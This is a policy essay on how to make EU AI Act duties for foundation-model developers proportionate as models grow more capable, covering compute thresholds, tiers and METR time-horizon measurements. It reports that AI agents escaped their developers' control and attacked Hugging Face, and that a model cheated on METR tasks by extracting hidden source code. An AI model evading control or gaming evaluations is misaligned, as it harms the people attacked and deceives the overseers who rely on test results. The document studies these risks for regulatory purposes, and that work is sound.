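# Designing Proportionate Obligations for Foundation Model Developers That Stay Effective as Models Grow More Capable

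## Foundation models and the laws that regulate their developers

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. The term dates from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), which gave GPT-3 as one of three examples. GPT-3 is a language model from the company OpenAI with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It could passably do a wide range of tasks, many of which nobody had explicitly trained it to do. The models behind today's chatbots and coding agents descend from it.

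The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, regulates artificial intelligence generally, and one chapter places duties on the companies that develop foundation models. Several US states have passed narrower laws on the most capable models. Legislators write such laws with current models in mind, and regulators then apply them to models built years later.

### How developers make a model, and who else handles it

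Developers make a foundation model in stages. The first and usually the most expensive is pre-training. A training program feeds the model an enormous quantity of text (or images, or sound) with a piece missing, typically the next word. The model guesses the missing piece, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely next time. This is called self-supervised learning, and it can use trillions of words because the text itself supplies the answers, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook or a court ruling takes some grasp of chemistry or law, so a model that learns to predict well also learns a good deal about the subjects in its training data.

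After pre-training, the developer usually fine-tunes the model. Fine-tuning is a much smaller round of training on chosen examples, which might teach the model to follow instructions or refuse certain requests. Other people then adapt the model for their own uses. Some fine-tune it again on material from their field, and many simply write instructions for it in plain language or connect it to their software.

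*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the people and firms involved into four roles: the provider of the foundation model, the fine-tuner, the integrator and the deployer. In a medical case, a laboratory trains a model, a second firm fine-tunes it on clinical texts, a third builds it into a diagnostic tool, and a hospital uses the tool on patients. One company can hold several of these roles, but if anyone may download the model, four unconnected parties may hold them.

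It is not obvious that the laboratory at the start of this chain should carry legal duties. The hospital decides which patients the tool is for and whether a doctor checks its answers, and the laboratory may never learn that the hospital exists. Much of the AI Act regulates uses for this reason. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page describes four levels of risk for AI systems, from banned uses such as social scoring, through high-risk ones such as software that sorts job applications, down to uses with little or no risk. A language model doesn't naturally belong to any one level, since the same model can sort CVs and write birthday greetings.

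Teichmann's case for duties on the developer rests on control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, but mainly on the first two. The developer chooses the training data, the design and the built-in safeguards, and a hospital that buys a finished tool can do little about a bad choice among them. The developer can also foresee some harms without knowing who its customers are, such as that a language model might write malware or make it easier to design a chemical weapon. Testing by the developer is also more efficient. If a thousand firms build on one model, its developer can test it once so that each firm doesn't have to repeat the tests, which most of them would lack the staff to do.

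The argument from control gets weaker once a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, for anyone to download. Teichmann argues that holding the original developer to some duties then becomes impractical, and that the burden moves to whoever deploys the model. That seems right for duties such as monitoring how people use the model. But the developer gives up all control of the model by publishing it, which is an argument for asking more of the developer beforehand.

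### The dangers the laws have in view

The heaviest duties concern a short list of dangers. Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code, developers of the most capable models must always assess four dangers, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025).

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse: a model might coach someone with no laboratory training through the making of a nerve agent, past the points where such a person would otherwise get stuck.
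- Cyber offence: a criminal might have a model search a hospital's software for an unpatched flaw and write the program that exploits it.
- Loss of control: in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) got beyond their developers' control and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.
- Harmful manipulation: a model might hold separate, tailored conversations with a million voters in the week before an election and mislead each of them.

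The Hugging Face attack is a real event, while the other three examples are illustrations. Punto Informatico's Italian news article *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital technology, raised the attack and similar incidents with the Commission's scientific experts in October 2026. Much of what these laws are meant to prevent has not happened yet, at least not on the scale legislators fear, so the laws have to be based partly on forecasts.

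The list of systemic risks is not exhaustive. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the Commission's version, which includes threats to fundamental rights. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that use a model. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

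### Counting the work that goes into a model

A model's dangers are hard to measure directly, so legislators have looked for a proxy they can count. The AI Act uses training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) performed in training a model. A FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on the kind of numbers computers use to represent fractions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both in a single figure, which developers can estimate fairly easily.

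By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training data, where a token is a word or part of one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, lists it as one of eight models that had passed 10^25 FLOP by August 2024, according to estimates from the research group Epoch.

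The figure measures how much computation was used to train a model. Two models trained with the same amount can differ a good deal in what they can do, and the Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

### The AI Act's two tiers

The AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for what most researchers would call a foundation model. The legal definition depends on whether a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which gives developers very little to check against. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had earlier distinguished foundation models from narrow ones by breadth of training data and breadth of use. It acknowledged that breadth is hard to define precisely and suggested that a regulator might list the designs or behaviours that mark a model as general.

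The Commission's guidelines use a simpler test. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Meeting these criteria is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained on a broad range of web text with 10^24 FLOP probably qualifies. A model trained with the same amount of compute does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech, only play chess, or only forecast the weather. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

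Every provider of a general-purpose model (the Act's word for whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name) has the duties of Article 53. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets them out:

- keep technical documentation on the model, covering such things as its architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption, and give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) on request;
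- give the firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

These duties apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, but a provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. A developer is exempt from the two documentation duties and the need for a representative if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence, publishes the weights and does not charge for the model. It must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary.

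Article 55 adds four duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it to bring out dangerous behaviour (adversarial testing); assess and mitigate the systemic risks; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office; and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. Open-source developers are not exempt from these duties. The duties apply throughout the model's life, which under the guidelines begins with its large pre-training run, and the Commission expects the provider to keep assessing risks through all later stages of development and use.

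A model enters this upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Because developers plan in advance how much computing power they will use, notification can be due before training is complete. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties stay in place while the Commission decides. The provider cannot rely on safeguards to make this argument, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and the safeguards are part of the mitigation that Article 55 already requires. The Commission can also designate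 a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Obligations increase sharply from one tier to the next. Bommasani and colleagues counted 25 requirements for general-purpose models in the Act. Most require a developer to disclose information, usually to governments or to firms further down the supply chain. Apart from one requirement on copyright, they found that the requirements to do more than disclose apply only to the upper tier. A developer whose model falls just below that tier must therefore produce documentation, but Article 53 does not require it to test the model for any of the four dangers.

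### The timetable

The Commission's first draft had no rules on foundation models. Two years later, the European Parliament added rules that treated all providers alike. The final text has the two tiers. The 2023 and 2024 legislative dates below come from europeansources.info, and the last date comes from *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
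| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position, which includes duties for foundation models |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reach political agreement |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, formally approve the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of general-purpose model providers begin to apply |
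| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin, fines included |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but model providers had to comply a year earlier. *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) attributes the earlier date to Recital 179 of the Act's preamble, which cites how quickly the technology was advancing and being adopted. During that first year the duties were binding, but the Commission could not fine anyone for a breach. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because older models have a grace period, a model that reached the EU market in July 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while one that arrived a month later had to comply from its first day.

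The Act's first revision did not change these dates. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the duties on model providers have applied since August 2025 and the power to fine them since August 2026.

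### Fitting the risk, and going on fitting it

A law regulating foundation model developers can cover the wrong models from the day it takes effect. It may cover too much, making a small company with a weak model pay for tests that were never going to find anything, or too little, leaving out a model that could help someone make a weapon. The principle of proportionality guards against the first error by requiring that a duty suit its aim, go no further than needed and impose no more burden than its benefit justifies.

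Foundation models keep changing, but the EU AI Act's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP stays the same until the European Commission changes it. If computing gets cheaper, more and more ordinary models will cross the threshold, and if training methods improve, a dangerous model may stay below it.

The Commission expects the bar for "most advanced models" to adjust automatically as capabilities increase. This keeps the upper tier from filling up with models that have become ordinary, but some of them could still be dangerous. A model that could coach a novice through making a nerve agent in 2026 could still do so in 2030, when it might no longer count as one of the most advanced.

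## Why a law must anticipate models not yet built

The argument that legislators should write for later models than the ones they know runs like this:

1. A law binds developers some time after legislators fix its text, and keeps binding them for years.
2. The capabilities of the best models change greatly over that time.
3. A text fitted to the models of the day will therefore miss some of the later risk, or misjudge it.
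4. Amending a law is slow.
5. So legislators have to write text that will work for models nobody has seen.

Most of this holds for the AI Act, but the usual figure for the delay is wrong, and the rate of change is less certain than the popular charts suggest.

### The delay before a law binds

The AI Act's duties on model developers took effect after one year, though its fines have a two-year delay. People who argue that a law must anticipate models not yet built tend to say that two years pass before a law takes effect, which overstates the delay for these duties.

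Counting from entry into force also understates the text's age. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council had settled its substance by the political agreement of December 2023, when GPT-4 was still the leading model. The duties began to apply nearly 20 months after that agreement, and the Commission could not impose fines until nearly 32 months after it.

Shortening the delay would help less than it seems, because even a law that bound developers from the day of the final vote would apply to models built in later years, until someone changed it.

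### How far models move in two years

Training compute is the easiest thing to project. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the compute used to train frontier models has grown roughly four to five times a year over the past decade. At that rate, it would grow roughly 16 to 25 times in two years.

Compute is an input, though, and legislators care about what models can do. The best-known yardstick for that comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, where "length" means how long a human expert takes. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve:

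p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, a misreading that METR (2026) tried to correct in a note on the method's limitations. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance at every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

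*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, a little over four months. Over 24 months, the horizon would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months and 64-fold if it doubled every four months.

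| Interval under the AI Act | Months | Training compute | Horizon, doubling every 7 months | Horizon, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force to duties | 12 | ×4–5 | ×3 | ×8 |
| Political agreement to duties | 20 | ×10–15 | ×7 | ×32 |
| Entry into force to enforcement | 24 | ×16–25 | ×11 | ×64 |
| Political agreement to enforcement | 32 | ×40–73 | ×24 | ×256 |

Using only data since 2024, METR's doubling time is 89 days, which would give almost 300-fold growth over 24 months. Projected growth for the same two years therefore ranges from 11-fold to almost 300-fold, depending on which past years one extrapolates from.

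METR's estimates for actual models give a check on these projections.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, with cheating counted as failure | 5–40 hours |

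GPT-5 came out in the month the Act's duties began. On these figures, its horizon was 59 times that of the GPT-4 the negotiators knew, well above even the factor of 32 in the faster column. But METR's earlier set of tasks had given horizons of 8.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 138 minutes for GPT-5, a factor of only 16. METR more than tripled the measured growth, mostly by revising its tasks. METR (2026) then corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

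Equal multiples may not be equal gains in capability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 of the tasks. Tasks that take a human 30 minutes were barely harder for a model than those that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. The increase from 3.6 minutes to 30, which accounts for a factor of eight in the 59-fold rise, was therefore easier to achieve than the rest.

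The method becomes less reliable at the top of its range. METR's set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and in January METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks, so few were left that could show the limit of its abilities. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the model's measured time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

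GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to measure because it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement, and it warns on its tracking page that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

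It is unclear how far these findings carry over to ordinary work, since METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that time horizons on real research tasks are much shorter. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. METR's own November 2026 update partly supports his view. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on checkable tasks remains exponential, but models are weaker on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

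Even the lowest measured figure, a sixteenfold rise in 21 months, is enough to make a law written in 2023 questionable in 2025. Models' weakness on tasks that require judgment is also less reassuring for some dangers than for others. A computer can check whether a program has broken into a hospital's network, so cyber offence probably belongs with the tasks on which models are improving quickly. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they provide very little evidence of how quickly models are getting better at manipulating voters or coaching a novice in a laboratory.

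### What the 2021 draft left out

The AI Act nearly became law without a way to regulate the most important models of its time. *A law for foundation models*, a 2023 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains why. The Commission's April 2021 draft followed the approach of EU product safety law, which works well for a toaster or a toy. The manufacturer states what the product is for, and the product is judged on whether it is safe for that purpose. This approach doesn't work for a foundation model, which has countless possible purposes, many of which its developer never thought of.

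The draft would have covered a foundation model only once someone had built it into a product with a specific purpose, such as a recruitment tool. The firm that built the product would have been responsible for faults in training data it could not inspect, and could have been fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, while the model's developer would have had no obligations.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the EU legislature was still considering the draft AI Act, and Parliament responded by adding Article 28b. Bas, Salinas and colleagues (2024), in *The EU AI Act*, count seven requirements in the article for all developers of foundation models and three more for developers of generative ones. They note that most of the seven resemble duties the draft already placed on high-risk systems, but are briefer and vaguer.

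GPT-3 had been out for most of a year when the Commission published its draft of the Act. The drafters overlooked a kind of model that already existed but was still niche, so closer attention to current research might have helped them as much as foreseeing ChatGPT. They were also lucky that ChatGPT appeared before the Act was in force. Had it appeared in 2025, filling the gap would have required an amendment.

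Some parts of a law go out of date much faster than others. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a model built in 2030 as for one built in 2023, but a numerical threshold, a list of tests or a product category can become outdated quickly. Legislators could write everything in general terms, but developers would then have little guidance. Article 28b called for "appropriate levels" of safety and cybersecurity, and mentioned evaluation by independent experts only as an example of how to achieve them. Bas and colleagues worried that so little detail would turn the obligations into mere recommendations.

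### Whether legislators can just amend the text

The AI Act took just over three years to get from proposal to final approval, but its gaps may be closed faster, since its first revision took about eight months. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The high-risk duties it postponed would have begun six days later.

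So amendment can be fast, at least when a deadline is close and the change lightens companies' obligations. An amendment adding duties probably wouldn't move as fast, since companies would have reason to resist it and no fixed date would force a vote. Even eight months is long enough for two doublings at the faster rate. The Act does let the Commission change certain parts, including the compute threshold, by delegated act, without a new legislative procedure. Bas and colleagues concluded that how long the Act lasts will depend on how well the institutions use such tools to adapt it.

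Slow amendment is a reason to write laws that can cope with future models, but not a reason for legislators to try to predict those models. They would probably do it badly, since even specialists do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls estimating that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. About a month later, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, already half the year-end forecast. If horizons doubled every four months from there, they would reach about 68 hours by the end of the year. A legislator who had based a law on the first forecast would have wanted to revise it within weeks.

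Legislators have an easier task if they specify what a developer must do once a model reaches a given level of capability, whenever that happens. They then need some idea of which capabilities would be dangerous, but they don't need to predict when models will have them.

### Legislating later, on better evidence

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem with waiting until a technology's risks are clear, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, society can change its course easily but can't yet see why it should. By the time the harm is plain, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Governments may impose useless or unnecessary measures if they act on thin evidence, but if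 they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared for a risk that arrives suddenly.

The United Kingdom has mostly waited to regulate AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this back to 2016, when a House of Commons committee judged that further study should come before regulation. In 2018 a House of Lords committee found existing rules sufficient. In its 2021 strategy, the government left the question of wider rules to a later white paper, and in a 2022 policy paper it asked regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than hypothetical ones. In 2023 it set up an AI Safety Institute and hosted the first international summit on AI safety, but it still did not regulate the development of frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised to legislate but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

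The institute gave Britain people who study the risks of advanced models, which a government needs before it can write a sensible duty. Yet in nine years of study, ministers never thought the evidence good enough to act on, though politics surely had something to do with that too.

Waiting for better evidence doesn't remove the lag between a law and the models it governs. If a parliament passes a law in 2028 using evidence from 2027, the law will apply to the models of 2030, but the evidence will be about models that developers have since replaced. Legislators also can't count on the evidence getting better. When METR estimated the length of tasks that models can complete, the upper end of its interval was about five times the lower end for GPT-4 and 13 times for Opus 4.6. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still say that these capabilities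 "are getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the International AI Safety Report needed an update within its first year.

Some of the missing evidence exists only inside the companies. A government can obtain it by requiring them to test models and report incidents, so an early law of that kind can help lawmakers decide what a later, stricter law should contain.

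The case for waiting is strongest where harm would build up slowly and could be undone, because a legislature then loses little by watching first. It is weak for a harm such as a novice making a nerve agent, where the first clear evidence might come only after people have died.

### Locking in mistakes

Rules for models that don't exist yet involve guesswork, and a guess is hard to reverse once it is in a statute. Suppose legislators had read METR's chart as a forecast for all work, assumed that models would be running year-long projects unattended by 2027, and required costly safeguards from that year. If Naam is right, developers would be paying to guard against a capability their models didn't have.

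Article 28b was nearly a mistake of this sort. *A law for foundation models* warned that applying it to every developer would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had the money and expertise to comply. The essay proposed limiting the duties to a short list of "systemic" foundation models, and the final text's upper tier follows much the same idea. A firm that has already paid to comply with a rule also has a reason to defend it, because the rule now burdens its smaller rivals more.

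The compute threshold may become outdated, because it reflects a period when developers improved models mainly by training them with more computation. Bengio and colleagues report that the striking gains of 2025 on mathematics and science questions came largely without larger training runs. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR later studied Anthropic's internal research and estimated that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up.

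Conditional duties limit the damage from a wrong guess about what future models can do. For example, a law might require a developer to protect a model's weights against theft by a foreign state only if the model can help a novice make a chemical weapon. If no model ever gains this ability, nobody pays for the protection. Developers still have to pay to test for it, and for a small firm with a weak model, that cost may be most of the burden. The law therefore has to decide who must test.

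Lawmakers can still make mistakes when they stay close to the present. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act speculated very little about future models, and ChatGPT exposed a gap in it within 20 months.

### Waiting for standards

A narrower proposal is to pass the law but delay its duties until technical standards exist. Standards are detailed documents that set out how a company can meet a legal requirement. If a law requires a system to be "robust" and there is no standard for demonstrating this, companies have to guess what the regulator will accept. This is harder for small companies, which have fewer lawyers.

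The Commission used this reasoning in its Omnibus proposal, which would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. The final text set fixed dates instead, with a later date for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys. According to Mondaq, the final text did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

There are decent reasons for the difference. The duties on general-purpose models had already applied for almost a year, and since July 2025 the Code of Practice had given developers a way to show compliance, which is much of what a standard would do. A tool that sorts job applications will be doing roughly the same job in 2028, so a standard written for it now should still fit. Tests for foundation models become outdated faster. METR published its first time-horizon results in March 2025, enlarged the task set in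 January 2026, and by May warned that even the larger set could no longer reliably measure the top models.

Parliament acknowledged in the preamble to its 2023 draft that methods for outside audits of foundation models were still being developed and that the industry was still working out how to assess them. Bas and colleagues accepted that the companies might be best placed to assess their models for the time being, but pointed out that competition could push some of them to take fewer precautions. Postponing the duties would leave that pressure in place. In the meantime, developers would still choose their own tests and would not have to show anyone the results.

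## What makes an obligation proportionate

Requiring developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and show someone the results costs money and can delay a release. This burden is much easier to justify for a model that might help a novice make a nerve agent than for one that can only write product descriptions. EU legislators must consider this difference because the treaty under which they act limits the burdens they may impose.

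### The test in EU law

Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action must not exceed what is necessary to achieve the aims of the treaties. The Court of Justice has developed this into a test of suitability, necessity and balance. A measure is suitable if it can help achieve its aim. It is necessary if no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well. It is balanced if the disadvantages it causes are not out of proportion to the aim.

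Suppose a law required every foundation model developer to hire outside experts to test whether its model could help someone make a nerve agent. The duty would be suitable only if the tests could detect that ability and there were enough experts to test every model. It would be unnecessary for a model that had already scored very poorly on a cheap set of chemistry exam questions. For a model that scored well, legislators would still have to weigh the danger against the experts' fees and the delay.

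Judges apply the test lightly to legislation. In *Fedesa* (1990), makers and distributors of veterinary medicines challenged an EU ban on giving certain hormones to livestock. The Court held that it would strike down such a measure only if the measure was manifestly inappropriate to its aim. It has given legislators similar discretion in other fields that call for complex political and economic choices, so a developer would probably struggle to overturn the AI Act's duties in court. In practice, proportionality therefore matters most while legislators are drafting the law.

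### Severity, means and reach

Article 5(4) does not specify what a burden on an AI developer should be proportionate to. It could be the severity of the harm the model might cause, the developer's resources, or the model's reach, meaning how many people and products use it.

In 2023, the developers with the most resources and the widest reach were mostly the same few companies. The Brussels think tank Bruegel used both criteria in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, which proposed reserving the full set of duties for "systemic" foundation models. Bruegel reasoned that the firms behind these models could better afford to comply, and that a small firm with few customers would tend to do less damage. The proposal followed the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on very large online platforms. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024)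 also argues that a high compliance cost is easier to justify while only a handful of well-resourced companies have to bear it, but says it is unclear whether frontier development will stay that expensive.

Suppose a company of 40 people trains a highly capable model and releases the weights for free. It has little money and, on the day of release, no users, so means and reach both suggest light duties, but severity suggests the heaviest ones if the model can help a novice make a nerve agent. During the negotiations, Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, proposed that in a similar case, a small company or research non-profit releasing an advanced open model could apply for a waiver from some duties. Its reasons were that outsiders can inspect an open model more easily and that such a developer can't carry the same burden as a very large company.

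The waiver is hard to defend for a danger of this kind. One poisoner who downloads the weights is enough to cause harm, whatever the size of the company that released them. Outsiders can inspect the model, but if they find a serious danger, nobody can recall the copies.

The company's lack of money seems more relevant to who should pay for the tests than to whether anyone should run them. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested funding the AI Office through a fee on developers above some threshold, noting in *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) that the European Medicines Agency gets 80% of its budget from the companies it regulates. Such a fee could also pay for testing a poor developer's model.

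A model's reach should count for more when harm adds up across users. A slight bias against older job applicants does little damage if only one firm uses the model, but a great deal if ten thousand firms do.

### Weighing a duty against its cost

Economists would put the balancing step as an inequality. A duty is worth imposing if

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

where p₀ is the probability of the harm without the duty, p₁ is the probability with it, H is the size of the harm in money, and C is what the duty costs.

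Suppose, using invented figures, that a duty costs €5 million and the harm it addresses would cost €10 billion. The duty is worth its cost only if it cuts the probability of the harm by more than 1 in 2,000. If the probability was already below 1 in 2,000, the duty can't be worth its cost even if it removes the risk completely, which is a reason to exempt models too weak to pose a greater risk than that.

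On the same figures, if the law puts the duty on 100 developers and only one has a model that could cause the harm, the total cost is €500 million, and the duty must cut the probability of harm by more than 1 in 20 to justify that cost. A trigger that applied the duty only to that developer would bring the required reduction back to 1 in 2,000.

A test reduces the probability of an attack only if someone acts on a bad result, by adding safeguards or holding back the model. A duty to test with no duty to act could still be useful, since the government would learn what models can do, but it is a much weaker way of preventing an attack.

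An obligation's costs extend beyond what the developer pays to comply. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, follow the OECD in counting the costs of paperwork, product redesign, and government administration of the rules. They treat lost opportunities separately and think these may be larger over time. One study they cite found that the EU's data protection regulation drove about a third of available apps out of the Google Play store, and that the value consumers got from apps also fell by about a third.

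Whether an obligation is proportionate depends only on the costs and benefits it adds. If a developer would have run the tests anyway, requiring them adds little cost and little safety, at least until competition gives the developer a reason to stop.

### When nobody knows the probability

There is no long record of novices making nerve agents with a model's help, so nobody can calculate p₀ from past cases, as an insurer can for house fires. One alternative is to calculate how much a duty would have to reduce the probability to be proportionate, then ask whether that reduction is believable. Experts can at least argue sensibly about whether a duty would achieve a reduction of 1 in 2,000.

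This formula stops working when the losses are extreme. If the harm is €10 trillion, a duty costing €5 million needs to lower its probability by only 1 in 2 million. No expert can tell a reduction that small from zero, so nearly any duty with a plausible argument behind it would pass, even two opposite ones. For example, a duty to publish a model's weights might help outsiders find its flaws, and a duty to keep them secret might stop a terrorist from using them. Either could lower the probability of harm by 1 in 2 million.

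An average also treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing €10 billion as equal to a certain loss of €10 million. A society can absorb and learn from the smaller loss, but perhaps not the larger one.

The usual reply is the precautionary principle. In its 1998 judgments on mad cow disease, the Court of Justice held that EU institutions may act against a health risk before its reality and seriousness are fully apparent. But the Commission's guidance from 2000 still requires precautionary measures to be proportionate, to take account of costs and benefits, and to remain open to review as the science develops.

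The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted foundation model developers to bear the burden of proving safety, as makers of the riskiest medical devices do in the United States. Developers would release a model in stages, limit who could use and modify it, and delay wider release if serious problems appeared. The institute contrasted this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users while still a test version. Staged release gives developers time to learn how likely harm is while few people are exposed, so nobody needs to know the probability beforehand.

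Critics answer that caution can also kill people, and their usual example is nuclear power. *Radical Optionality* recounts their argument that rules against speculative dangers kept cheap, clean reactors from being built, and that air pollution those reactors could have prevented has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality requirements account for 23% of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41% of the cost of steel.

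This is a strong argument for counting a technology's benefits, but a weaker one against a few months of testing. A country that gives up on a reactor may burn coal for decades instead, whereas three months of testing only delays a model's release. The comparison would be closer if small requirements piled up over the years until few companies could meet them. O'Keefe and Frazier attribute a large share of nuclear power's rising costs to increased and changing safety rules. That risk is a good reason to prefer precautionary duties that regulators can drop when the evidence changes.

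### The 2023 dispute over tiers

Parliament's Article 28b placed the same basic duties on every developer of a foundation model. By October 2023, Spain, which was chairing the Council, was seeking a three-tier compromise. Transparency duties would apply to all foundation models. Further duties would apply to "very capable" models, identified by computing power, and to widely used general-purpose systems, identified by their number of business or consumer users. The plan took both severity and reach into account, and almost every side objected to it.

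The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, proposed tiers based on severity alone in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023). It argued that models with more general capabilities are riskier, and that training compute could stand in for generality until someone found a better measure. More than 400 providers of generative AI systems would have had the lightest duties, about 14 providers of general-purpose models would have had more, and about 10 providers of cutting-edge models would have had the full set. Six companies were in both upper groups. By these counts, the great majority of firms would never have faced the expensive requirements.

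Google agreed that capability mattered but rejected compute as a measure of it. Its paper for the negotiators, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, describes two hypothetical models trained with equal compute, only one of which had careful data checks and continuous safety testing. Sorting by compute would put both in the same tier, even though they differ greatly in safety. Google preferred to sort models by their performance in evaluations.

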